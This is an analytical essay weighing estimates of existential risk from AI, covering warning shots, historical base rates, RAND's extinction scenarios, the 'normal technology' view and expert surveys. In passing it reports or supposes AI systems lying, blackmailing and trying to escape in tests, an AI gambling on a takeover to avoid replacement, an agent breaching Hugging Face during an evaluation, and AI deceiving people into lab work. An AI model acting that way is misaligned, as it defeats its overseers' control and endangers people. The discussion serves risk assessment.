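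MacAskill, who also reviewed the book in 2025, expects very fast progress but not an instant leap. His best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, the field will make three to five years of progress, at current rates, in one year. He gives perhaps a 10–20% chance to a much larger acceleration, and thinks this estimate may largely explain why he is more optimistic than some colleagues. Leike also expects the change to be continuous, but warns that automated AI research could leave little time to learn how to align a superintelligence.

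Slower progress would leave more time for warning shots. Alexander gives a 50% chance of one before the point of no return, counting only an AI disaster or near-disaster that frightens people about as much as terrorism did after 11 September 2001 or COVID did in March 2020. One could come from a misaligned AI that expects its developers to replace it soon and gambles on a plan that will probably fail, since waiting would gain it nothing. But companies may be slow to give AI control of dangerous systems, and a superintelligence might emerge in a laboratory before they do and be clever enough to wait.

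In *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence won't destroy a tenth of the planet. The systems that make clumsy mistakes will be much weaker than the ones that could kill everyone, so people may draw the wrong lesson. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, companies might say they need to build better AI to defend against the next attack. Adelstein finds this implausible if the attack killed millions. He also expects at least some warnings to come from AI that is clearly acting against its developers, which would be harder to explain away.

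### Whether governments would act

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a frightening event would make governments respond sensibly. By August 2025, they wrote, humanity had barely reacted to reports of AI systems lying, blackmailing people and trying to escape in tests. They also repeat Soares's point about COVID and virus research. Adelstein answers that people are much more likely to ban a new technology that has just killed millions than to tighten the rules on an old one and, like Carlsmith, points to the retreat from nuclear power.

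The authors allow that a small disaster could lead to a large response. After the September 11 attacks, the United States overthrew the largely unrelated government of Iraq because some officials already wanted to and now had an excuse. They suggest that politicians already worried about superintelligence could likewise use a minor AI disaster to ban it. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* considers pandemics, military uses of AI and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and finds it "quite plausible" that no warning shot will produce an adequate response. This is a reason to prepare now, but it falls well short of showing that governments will almost certainly fail.

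Alexander gives a 15% chance that negotiations would produce a good pause if the United States approached China about one today. He gives a higher chance, 40%, to a pause before the point of no return, partly because a warning shot or a new American government could change what is politically possible. Greenblatt also thinks the outcome depends heavily on effort. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, he has written that political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7%.

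The book's claim is conditional on someone building superintelligence with methods like today's, so a complete government ban would save people without contradicting it. If a government slowdown gave researchers time to align a superintelligence that people then built safely, that would contradict the claim only if the methods used were still similar to today's. Both outcomes count as survival in an overall p(doom), though.

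### Trusting the argument as a whole

The forecaster Nuño Sempere raised a more general doubt in a January 2023 essay, *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*. He distrusts long chains of reasoning built from imprecise concepts, because each step can seem reasonable even if the conclusion is wrong. The book's use of "want" shows how this might happen. Stockfish wants to win in the sense that it picks good moves, but it has no plans for anything beyond the board. The takeover argument depends on a system that wants things in the outside world and will pursue them over long periods. Yudkowsky and Soares can point out that companies are already trying to build such systems, but that is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

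Sempere also worries that selection affects which arguments reach people. Someone who finds the case for AI doom convincing may spend years refining it, while someone who finds it weak will usually work on something else. A reader could therefore meet many polished arguments for doom and few good replies, even if the case were poor. This is a reason to be less impressed by the number of arguments, but it doesn't show a mistake in any of them. AI companies also have commercial reasons to spread reassuring arguments, so there is selection in the other direction too.

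Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) treat the book as the closest thing to a standard case for doom and criticise its evidence. One defender of the book fairly pointed out that finding the evidence unconvincing is not a reason to think the conclusion is false. Someone who put the chance of doom at 10% before reading the book and learned nothing from it should still put it at 10%.

### What it takes to go above 90%

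Adelstein's estimate shows how much would have to change for doom to be nearly certain. He lists five ways humanity might avoid being killed or disempowered by misaligned AI, and gives each a probability assuming the others have failed.

| Way out | Chance that it works | Risk remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Methods like today's give acceptable values | 70% | 27% |
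| Better methods solve alignment | 70% | 8.1% |
| A near miss leads people to shut AI down | 60% | 3.2% |
| AI proves unable to kill or disempower everyone | 20% | 2.6% |

This is near the low end of the middle position, and Adelstein calls himself a rosy optimist by the standards of people who have studied the subject. He gives perhaps another 8% to AI causing extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways. His list is the kind Yudkowsky warns against when he describes the multiple-stage fallacy, so the individual numbers deserve more attention than the total.

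If Yudkowsky and Soares convinced him that alignment was hopeless, with or without better methods, the second and third rows would drop out and his estimate would rise to 0.90 × 0.40 × 0.80, or 29%. If he also became certain that no near miss would lead to a shutdown, the estimate would be 72%. To reach 90%, he would also have to be certain that AI could defeat humanity, and he couldn't go any higher without lowering his 10% chance that nobody builds it.

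The book's claim assumes that somebody builds superintelligence, which leaves four ways to avoid catastrophe. Giving each only a 5% chance of working would put the risk at 0.95⁴, or 81%. To get above 90%, a person would have to give them an average of no more than about 2.6% each. That means believing that the good behaviour of current models is almost no evidence of how superintelligence will behave, that AI researchers will be either too weak to help or too dangerous to trust, and that neither warnings nor human defences are likely to make a difference.

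Somebody could reach that position more easily if one belief supported all the others. A sudden jump in ability would make earlier tests unreliable, leave no time for AI to help with alignment, and give the new system a large lead over its rivals. Suppose the risk is 99% if there is such a jump and 30% if there isn't. (These figures are invented for illustration.) The total reaches 90% only if the chance of a jump is at least 87%:

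0.87 × 0.99 + 0.13 × 0.30 ≈ 0.90

MacAskill gives only a 10–20% chance to a much larger acceleration than he expects. Someone who doubts a sudden jump could still put the risk above 90% if they thought alignment was so hard that even decades of gradual work would probably fail. MacAskill asks how anyone could be so sure of that, when the work could include help from near-human AI and extra time gained by controlling misaligned systems or making deals with them. One commenter asked in return how anyone could be sure the work would be enough. Someone whose estimate is 10% or 50% has to answer a milder version of both questions, because neither estimate requires confidence that the work will succeed or that it will fail.

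Adelstein's low estimate is sensitive to the same doubts. If he lowered his two 70% chances for alignment to 40% each and changed nothing else, his estimate would rise from 2.6% to about 10%.

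## Testing the estimate against the case for negligible risk

Lowering a 10% estimate to 1% takes evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 11 in favour of safety, while raising it to 90% takes a ratio of 81 in the opposite direction. Sceptics offer four main arguments: the historical record, the physical difficulty of killing everyone, the slow spread of new technology, and the lack of a testable mechanism.

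### The historical record

Homo sapiens has lasted for roughly 300,000 years. If the risk of extinction had been even 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long would have been about 1 in 10 trillion. Volcanoes, asteroids and other ancient hazards must therefore be very unlikely to kill everyone in any one century. People have also predicted many technological disasters, and few have happened.

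But this record covers only the hazards that existed at the time, and nobody has yet lived alongside machines much smarter than people. The years without catastrophe since AI development began add little evidence. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* points out that the theory that AI will eventually kill everyone and the theory that it never will both predict an ordinary year for now. The likelihood ratio from one more ordinary year is therefore close to 1, unless the theories also disagree about how AI systems will behave in the meantime.

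To estimate a probability from history, a forecaster needs a reference class, which is a set of past cases to compare with the new one. The base rate is how often the event happened in that set. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk of an accident because they have data on similar drivers. AI resembles several very different things, and each suggests a different base rate. Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* gives this reference-class problem as one reason to keep such estimates out of government decisions.

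Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, calculated base rates for several classes. For *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, he combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters, and divided each death toll by the world population when the event began. Since 1500, 11 events have each killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade. He also found that events ten times as deadly are about ten times as rare:

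at least 1% of humanity killed: 2% a year

at least 10% of humanity killed: 0.2% a year, or about 5% over 25 years

The 5% is an extrapolation. A draft of the essay, Steinhardt's *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, lists 17 events since 230 BC that killed more than 1% of humanity. Only the Black Death (27%) and the Plague of Justinian (15%) killed more than a tenth. Two events in about 2,250 years is a rate of 0.09% a year, or 2% over 25 years, though older records are incomplete and the true rate may be higher. The pattern also can't continue all the way to extinction, because it would put that risk at 0.02% a year, implying about 60 extinctions in the time that humans have existed.

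Steinhardt found no case in which a new technology by itself caused a catastrophe on this scale. A sceptic can therefore treat AI as one more technology and start with a probability near zero, though how near depends on how many earlier technologies count as comparable. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, gives 1/(n + 2) after n cases without it. After 20 harmless technologies, the chance that the next one causes a catastrophe is 1/22, or 4.5%. After 1,000 it is 0.1%. To start below 1%, the sceptic has to count at least 99 technologies as comparable to AI, which is hard if the list is limited to technologies like electricity and nuclear weapons but easy if it can include washing machines. The rule tends to give high estimates because it starts by treating every possible frequency as equally likely. These estimates are also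 for killing 1% of humanity, and those for extinction would be lower.

The estimate can also be compared with extinction rates in other species. The fossil record suggests that a species has about a one in a million chance of going extinct each year, or 0.0025% over 25 years. But extinctions are much more common when a more capable species arrives. Of the 493 species of mammal heavier than 10 kilograms in Steinhardt's draft, 168, or about a third, died out between roughly 50,000 and 10,000 years ago. At the normal rate, about 4% would have died out. He thinks human hunting was probably the main cause outside the islands, with a changing climate contributing.

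*AI Reference Classes* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) combines many cases of this kind, including the effect of invasive mammals on island birds, to estimate what share of species a newly superintelligent species would drive extinct within fifty years. The share ranges from 0 to 67% across the cases, with a weighted arithmetic mean of 6.7% and a weighted geometric mean of 0.5%. The choice of average therefore determines whether the estimate is above or below 1%. The arithmetic mean is the better guide for someone who can't tell which case AI will resemble, for the same reason that Bates's geometric mean was a poor guide to betting.

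| What AI is classed as | Event | Starting figure |
|---|---|---|
| One more hazard for an ordinary species | Extinction | 0.0025% over 25 years |
| A new technology, after 20 or 1,000 harmless ones | At least 1% of humanity dies within a decade | 4.5% or 0.1% per technology |
| A cause of mass death, like war or plague | At least 10% of humanity dies | 5% over 25 years, from all causes together |
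| A more capable species | A given species goes extinct | 6.7% or 0.5% over 50 years |

The rows measure different events, so the 5% and the 0.0025% don't conflict. The rows also don't show which class deserves the most weight. To decide, Steinhardt asked what past causes of catastrophe had in common. Some were global from the start, like a change in climate, and the others could spread by copying themselves, like a virus, or by coordinating, like an army. AI can copy itself, and developers could probably train it to coordinate in much larger groups than people can. Very few technologies have both properties. He therefore expected AI to add 10 percentage points to the 5%, for a 15% chance that some event kills a tenth of humanity within 25 years. The extra 10 points are his own judgement, not a result from the historical data.

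His explanation of why extinctions are rare partly supports the sceptics. Predators seldom wipe out their prey, because the prey evolve defences and the predators starve when prey become scarce. Large mammals in sub-Saharan Africa, which evolved alongside humans, lost about 5% of their species, compared with 67% in Australasia, where humans arrived suddenly. People are adapting to AI as it improves, and AI still depends on them for electricity and repairs. But the African mammals had hundreds of thousands of years to adapt, and AI will depend on people only until machines can do this work. The record is still a good reason to start with a low probability and demand specific evidence before raising it.

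### The difficulty of killing everyone

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, thought AI might be unable to drive humans extinct because there are more than 8 billion people, who live almost everywhere and can adapt. His Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* describes how his team tested this idea. Their hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, so one convincing scenario would refute it. They asked only whether AI could cause extinction, not whether it would try.

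RAND published the study in May 2025, and The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes its conclusion about each scenario.

| Scenario | Finding | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | No plausible way for AI to cause extinction | The world's 12,000 or so warheads can't irradiate all usable farmland, and would raise less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs |
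| Engineered pandemics | The team could neither show that extinction was likely nor rule it out | AI would have to reach communities that isolate themselves |
| Deliberate heating of the planet | A true extinction threat that may refute the hypothesis | AI would have to get a few hundred megatons of powerful greenhouse gases made without anyone stopping it, and how it would do so is unclear |

The size of the human population makes extinction by pandemic difficult. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually rebuild the species. To leave only 5,000, the disease would have to kill about 99.99994%. The team nevertheless concluded that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone it reached. A less lethal disease might also be enough if it were followed by nuclear strikes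 on the surviving towns, and a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

Vermeer's team thought AI would need four things to succeed in any of the scenarios: the aim of causing extinction, control of the key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and the ability to keep running after humans were gone. They also thought none of the scenarios could happen by accident. The four requirements are demanding, but Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly build a system that meets them, perhaps unintentionally. The study gives no probability, so it can't by itself justify a figure below 1%.

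The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that the killing need not be quick or technically advanced. Human groups have committed genocide with simple weapons once they controlled the victims, and an AI that had permanently taken control could take as long as it needed. This weakens RAND's list, because an AI in control of the world would not need to hide a chemical plant or persuade anyone to run it, though it would still have to manage without human labour. It might not need to aim for extinction either, since people could die as a by-product of its industrial growth.

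In a CNN story carried by Scripps News in September 2026, Eric Xing, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University with doctorates in biology and computer science, argues that designing a deadly virus on a computer is a long way from making one. Making one requires the right sequence, the right temperature and the right order of steps, and he compares the work to building a Lego model without instructions. If making a virus were easy, he says, drug design would be easy too. Designs for chemical weapons are already on the internet, but laws, policing and control of supplies have kept the weapons rare.

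Thomas Larsen, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, replies that a much smarter AI could trick a person into doing the laboratory work. Researchers already ask AI which experiments to run. Soares suggests that an AI might use an automated laboratory and need nobody's help. Neither reply removes the difficulty Xing raises, since a person following an AI's instructions can also get the temperature wrong. But drug companies succeed after many failures, so the difficulty may only mean that an AI would need many attempts, and each attempt would give people another chance to notice.

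Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, makes a similar point about nuclear weapons. Operators keep nuclear facilities disconnected from the public internet, and she notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, had to enter on a USB drive. Her example also supports the other side, because the worm did get in with physical help, which is the kind of help Larsen worries about.

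These obstacles protect best against a sudden attack by a system only somewhat more capable than people. They make failed attempts more likely, and a failed attempt could alert people to the danger. They offer much less protection after a takeover, or against a system that can manufacture its own equipment. Soares worries that robots able to build power stations and more robot factories would give AI that ability. Elon Musk wants to build such robots, but has repeatedly missed his own deadlines for selling even the first ones.

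### Slow adoption and human control

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer the most developed alternative to the whole picture of superintelligence. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and reject the idea that it is like a separate species. They mean this view as a description of AI today, a prediction about its foreseeable future and advice on how to treat it. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, stresses that they don't consider AI unimportant.

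Narayanan and Kapoor separate the invention of a method, its use in products and its spread through society. In a talk also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan gave large language models as an example of an invention and an AI code editor as a product built on them. A model can improve quickly on tests while the later stages take much longer. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption in safety-critical work to lag decades behind what the technology can do, because institutions and regulators limit how fast it can happen.

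If that is right, a high exam score will not lead anyone to put an untested system in control of the power grid. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) adds that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. Companies, customers and governments therefore have many opportunities to limit the damage. In another 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no threshold of ability will produce sudden effects, so there would be no single moment at which humanity had to get everything right.

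They have kept to this view in 2026. Their list of essays, *At a glance*, includes one from May on whether AI risks require extraordinary government intervention, with a warning against skipping the hard work of ordinary governance. In June they argued that AI has not replaced software engineers and won't. In August they wrote, based on two case studies, that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. This bears directly on Hubinger's fear that AI systems will soon build their successors with little human help, but it only concerns what agents can do now, and two cases are a small sample.

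Adoption is also least likely to be slow at AI companies. They can use a new model for their own research as soon as they have trained it, without waiting for approval from hospitals or regulators. A system that became dangerous this way might do harm even if nobody else adopted it. Someone could therefore accept all of Narayanan and Kapoor's views on hospitals and power grids and still worry about what happens inside the companies.

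The break-in at Hugging Face counts against the claim that risks arise only at deployment, because the harm came from a test, before any customer was involved. According to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), an autonomous agent system carried out the intrusion from start to finish and stole internal credentials. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI's agents were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation at the time.

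Defenders of the normal-technology view can reply that running agents with a route to the outside world is a kind of deployment, and that better isolation would have stopped them. The damage was also limited. Hugging Face found no evidence that the attacker had tampered with its public models, and AI helped it detect the intrusion and work out what had happened. When the safety restrictions on leading models blocked some of that analysis, the company switched to another model, GLM. This looks more like an ordinary security failure than the start of a takeover.

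*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) suggests that the original essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true, but that would be no reason to reject it. Slow adoption is good evidence against a catastrophe in the next few years, especially one that requires AI to run critical infrastructure. It is weaker evidence against one in the next fifty years, because a technology that spreads slowly can still become widespread in that time.

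### The demand for a testable mechanism

Khlaaf objects more broadly that predictions of extinction aren't falsifiable, meaning that no possible observation would count against them. She regards falsifiability as the difference between science and religious argument. If Musk promises to put people on Mars within seven years, anyone can check whether he has a lander. Soares offers nothing comparable to check. He says a self-improving AI would find methods beyond human imagination and could start from almost nothing. Xing calls such appeals to an unfathomable intelligence "handwaving", which he thinks is acceptable in a debate but not as a basis for law.

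Soares is right that people can sometimes predict a result without knowing how it will come about. Anyone can predict that a strong chess program will beat a beginner, even without knowing which moves it will play. But we are confident of that because of thousands of past games, and no superintelligence has ever competed with humanity. The chess comparison explains why not knowing how a superintelligence would defeat humanity need not refute the prediction that it would, but it isn't evidence for that prediction.

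Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within a decade is also hard to test. Humanity's survival to 2036 would count only slightly against it, because he expects survival to be more likely than not, and if everyone dies, nobody will be left to check the forecast. The steps leading to that outcome are easier to test. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report found today's systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control. AI would first have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, reaching real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Researchers can measure all of these abilities before a catastrophe happens.

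Claims of safety should be falsifiable too. RAND's hypothesis was a falsifiable version of the claim that AI can't cause extinction, and the heating scenario may have refuted it. Someone who puts the risk below 1% because nobody has proved the danger should be able to name an observation that would raise the figure. Without a tested mechanism, all the estimates deserve less confidence, including the low ones.

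### Doubts about extinction, takeover and timing

Several of these arguments address something narrower than existential catastrophe. Vermeer counted only the complete elimination of the species, so his team set aside societal collapse and permanent loss of control. The Debrief reported a disagreement among other RAND experts that shows why the definition matters. Two of them doubted that AI is currently an irreversible threat, and one pointed to humanity's long record of resilience. Two others thought AI did threaten humanity's future, partly because outcomes other than extinction could also ruin it.

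The difference is large enough to change which camp someone belongs to. Greenblatt guesses that a takeover leads to extinction about a quarter of the time. Suppose RAND's work persuades somebody to cut that to 5%. They could then think a takeover is 19% likely and still put extinction by that route below 1%:

0.19 × 0.05 = 0.95%

On extinction, this person sounds like a sceptic. On disempowerment, they are well inside the middle position.

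Doubts about how soon advanced AI will arrive can also be mistaken for doubts that it is dangerous. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (July 2025) argued that AI able to threaten humanity was remote and that policymakers should attend to more urgent harms. It cited a survey in which 76% of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce general intelligence. But it also called building generally intelligent systems "extremely risky" until researchers make some progress on misalignment, so its low concern depended almost entirely on the belief that there was plenty of time.

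At least one of the reasons Brookings gave for thinking superintelligence was far away no longer holds. Brookings saw no evidence that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of a human technician. Six months later, Claude was already doing much of the routine work on Leike's team. This doesn't show that superintelligence is near.

Doubting that superintelligence will arrive soon also supports a low estimate of risk only for the near term. Someone who gives superintelligence a 3% chance of arriving by 2036, and a 25% chance of killing everyone if it arrives, puts the risk by 2036 at 0.75%. If they also give it an 80% chance of arriving by 2100, their estimate of the risk by then is 20%.

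### Staying below 1%

The four safeguards that Cappelen and colleagues describe give a way to check a very low estimate. They suppose that someone gives an 80% chance that AI never becomes extremely powerful, because of either scientific barriers or a ban. To keep the risk under 5%, that person must also give at least a 75% chance that alignment or oversight works if such systems do appear. Keeping it under 1% requires at least 95%, since 0.20 × 0.05 is 1%. If all four safeguards are equally reliable, each has to work more than 68% of the time even when the others have already failed. (Cappelen and colleagues are considering the next few thousand years, and they include near-extinction and loss of human autonomy as well as extinction. Someone forecasting extinction by 2050 can reach 1% more easily.)

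It is not absurd to believe that current methods will stall for decades, that companies will keep dangerous systems away from real power, and that takeover attempts will fail visibly and provoke a strong response. But the reasons for believing these things are not independent. Xing's laboratory obstacles, Narayanan and Kapoor's slow institutions and the hope of catching a failed attempt all depend on AI remaining weak enough for people and their institutions to restrain it, so they would all fail if it became too strong.

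Suppose the risk is 0.1% if AI stays within those limits and 20% if it doesn't. (The figures are invented for illustration.) To stay below 1% overall, a person has to be more than 95% sure that it will:

0.955 × 0.001 + 0.045 × 0.20 ≈ 1%

Someone who is 80% sure gets about 4%.

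## Weighing other people's estimates

In December 2024 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something comparably bad. A quarter answered 1% or less and a quarter answered 25% or more, according to figures that the commentator Richard Hanania reproduced. He observes that an outsider can usually trust experts when they agree, but that these experts disagree with each other.

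A forecaster who has reached 10% by working through the steps will therefore find plenty of experts with higher estimates and plenty with lower ones. Those estimates are still evidence, because some of the experts know things that the forecaster doesn't. How much weight the estimates deserve depends on how the experts came to be in the sample and whether they reached their numbers independently.

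### The main surveys

Katja Grace has led the AI Impacts survey four times since 2016, as she explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. For the latest round, her team emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that about 10% replied, and that 1,580 people remained after the team removed those it had invited by mistake. In the general question, the team asked for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no deadline. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. AI Impacts published the results only in September 2026, so they describe what researchers thought almost two years ago.

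In the previous round, held in October 2023, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. When people answer in round numbers, a few changed answers can move the median from one round number to the next, so the median can double while the mean hardly changes. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that between 38% and 51% of respondents in 2023 gave at least a 10% chance, depending on the wording. In 2024 the share was 51% for three wordings combined. Researchers had probably become more worried, but by less than the doubling of the median suggests.

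Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes headlines about the 2023 round that said researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. But 5% was the median of widely scattered answers, and the question also covered disempowerment, which respondents can interpret in different ways. Small changes in wording can also change the answers a great deal. In the 2024 round, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. Portfolio notes that the survey team doesn't know why the gap is so large.

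The Forecasting Research Institute avoids some of this vagueness by asking about deaths. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked its panel of AI experts how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median answers for two scenarios. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the experts put the risk at 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI matches or beats the best humans at both mental and physical work by then, they put it at 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100.

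Both figures are conditional on how fast AI progresses, so neither is the panel's overall estimate. Someone who gave the rapid scenario a 25% chance and the slow one 75% would get an overall estimate of 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2%, or 4%. That still isn't an estimate of existential risk, because it includes disasters that kill a tenth of humanity but from which the survivors might recover, and it excludes an AI takeover that kills no one.

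The same experts gave a median probability of 62% to a smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The superforecasters' median was 70%, and members of the public gave 35%.

Higher estimates come from people who work on the problem. The 59 safety leaders surveyed in February 2026 had a median estimate of 25% and a mean of 34%. Half gave between 14% and 50%, nine gave 70% or more, and the lowest answer was 5%. The question did not name AI as the cause, though several respondents' comments were about AI.

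The Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a recent project described by Tim Harford in the Financial Times, uses AI systems to make the forecasts. Its team includes Philip Tetlock, the psychologist known for his research on forecasting. The AI forecasters put the chance that AI kills about a tenth of humanity at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. They also forecast much smaller losses, such as a thousand deaths or a billion pounds, and people will be able to check some of those predictions fairly soon.

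| Who answered | When | Outcome | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | October 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, no deadline | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | The same | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| 59 safety leaders | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, cause not stated | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| Panel of AI experts | May to June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of humanity by 2100 | Median 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
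| AI forecasters | Reported September 2026 | AI kills about 10% of humanity by 2050 | Under 5% |

A high estimate may only reflect a low threshold for catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk in late 2025. They judged that 18 of these each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if nothing special is done. The expert panel gave a 1% chance by 2030, even if progress is rapid, but its threshold was much higher, at about 800 million deaths. In the study, an outcome could count as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion.

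### Who ends up in the sample

Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience gave an average estimate of 50.5%, about three times the mean among AI researchers in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes much of the gap to the kind of person who goes to such an event. The question was also worded slightly differently, and more than two years of AI progress separated the two surveys.

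People choose careers in a similar way. As an invented example, suppose that a tenth of AI researchers put the risk at 30% and the rest put it at 1%, for an average of 3.9%. If the worried tenth are 20 times as likely to go into safety work, they will make up about 69% of the safety field. The average estimate there will be 21%, more than five times the average for all AI researchers, although nobody has learned anything by joining the field.

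The February survey probably contains a lot of this. One critic said that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a particular set of views, and had then asked them to read memos by some of the most prominent people who held those views. An organiser accepted the point about invitations for an event devoted to existential risk, but doubted that the memos had changed many answers.

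Public interviews are even more selective. The non-profit Palisade Research released videos of twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They included Irving, who repeated his estimate of about 50%, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who gave at least 10% and called that absurdly high. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade admits that it found people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were more likely to agree to take part, and that too many came from safety teams.

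Selection can also make survey estimates of risk too low. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may contain too many optimists, who are more likely to enter the field. AI Impacts' sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues it draws on. Researchers at these companies see new models first but are also paid to build them, and nobody knows which way having too few of them biases the result.

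The worried people may still be right, and they may have gone into safety work because they examined the arguments and found them sound. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) offers some support for this. Field emailed 1,090 people with a background in machine learning or AI safety, and 111 replied. About 63% of the respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the standard term for the argument that almost any aim gives an AI a reason to seek power. The least worried respondents were the least familiar with such concepts, and Field thinks this gap in knowledge strongly affects how people judge the risk.

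Another explanation for the correlation is that worried people read about AI safety. Only about ten of Field's respondents were safety researchers, and most of them came from a fellowship in the subject, so they were bound to know its vocabulary. The most worried respondents also knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so if unfamiliarity is a reason to discount low estimates, it is also a reason to discount high ones slightly.

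### What happened when the two sides argued

If people give low estimates mainly because they haven't studied the arguments, studying them should raise their estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute has tested this twice.

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and brought superforecasters together with experts on AI, nuclear war and biological threats. By the end, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. The two groups differed most over AI. The superforecasters' median for extinction caused by AI was 0.38%, the figure Véliz found more believable than the labs' numbers. The organisers offered money for persuasive arguments, but few people changed their minds, according to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

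The format may partly explain this. Participants who commented on the announcement described large teams of mostly anonymous usernames, hastily written notes and waits of a week or more for a reply. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The experts also had much closer ties to the effective altruism community, and 42% of them had been to one of its meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

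In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The eleven concerned participants were all domain experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in effective altruism. They read, wrote and held video calls over eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

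The concerned group's median probability of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants who changed their estimates said the arguments were not the reason. The Forecasting Research Institute found that each side could summarise the other's case well, so ignorance of the arguments can't explain most of the gap between them. This weakens Field's explanation, at least for people willing to put two weeks' work into the question.

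The institute also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would conclude by 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, said that the sceptics gave this about a 1% chance, and that such a finding would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%, still far below the concerned group's. On average, participants expected one of the best cruxes to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups.

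The two groups also wanted different evidence. The concerned group expected to learn most from progress in alignment research, while the sceptics wanted to see lethal technologies or an AI system seeking power. Neither group expected to learn much from AI's economic effects over the next few years.

The two groups agreed about how capable AI will become, though people often assume they don't. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically important kinds of thinking, and the concerned group gave 88%. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or very low human wellbeing within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. These estimates are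 close partly because the deadline is longer and partly because the outcomes include more than existential catastrophe. Still, citing the sceptics' 0.12% as evidence that AI is safe overlooks the 30% chance they gave to serious harm over the longer period.

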